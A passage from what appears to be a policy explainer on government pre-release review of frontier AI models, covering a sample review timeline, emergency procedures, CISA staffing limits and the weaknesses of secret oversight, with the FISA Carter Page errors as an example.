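| 49 | The developer releases the model. | Anyone can test it. Officials publish a summary of their findings, including one reviewer's view that they ended the order too soon. |

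If officials had not acted by day 30, the developer could have released the model on day 31, so the order delayed the release by 18 days. Without a successful fix, the bill would have let the provisional order run until day 75 and a final order until as late as day 165, or later if renewed. The bill's emergency procedure does not include the judge's early review, the public notice on day 30 or equal access for CISA.

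The water companies could protect themselves on day 10 without knowing anything about the model. The public notice on day 1 would leave out the developer's name, because the name could help spies find an unreleased model.

### Would these rules make officials too slow?

An official who has hours to prevent an attack cannot wait for a panel, a judge and four committees. In the example, the judge and the committees examine the order after it takes effect on day 30. If the danger were too urgent to wait for the warning and the technical assessment, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary skip those too.

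Staffing is a more serious problem. If four developers each submitted four models a year, and each review took 30 days, the reviews would total 480 days a year, so officials would usually have one or two under way at once. A well-funded agency could manage that, but CISA is already short of staff. If developers could release a model whenever officials didn't respond by the deadline, a dangerous model could reach the public because nobody had time to finish testing it. Congress would need to fund the reviews as well as set the deadline.

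### Does oversight work in secret?

People who oversee a secret programme usually depend on the agency that runs it for their information, and often for their clearances. The court that approves surveillance of suspected spies normally hears only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications the court had approved to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

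That failure also shows the value of having more than one overseer, since the inspector general could read files that the judges had not seen. With a log of an agency's questions to a model, an overseer could similarly find something that officials had left out of a report to Congress.

Secret oversight also works better when outsiders can later check some of the results. If officials report that a model cannot break into a certain kind of network, and independent researchers get it to do so a week after release, the public has evidence that the tests were poor, even without seeing the test questions. Officials could also publish a hash of the full report on release day, which would let people detect later changes once they have the report itself.

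Overseers may still grow closer to an agency over the years. An expiry date would make officials defend a programme with evidence of its results. The Senate bill described in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require developers to join an Energy Department testing programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. De Mooy would send the rules back to Congress sooner if officials repeatedly failed to report. Congress set no expiry date when it created Restricted Data in 1946, and the category is still in force 80 years later.
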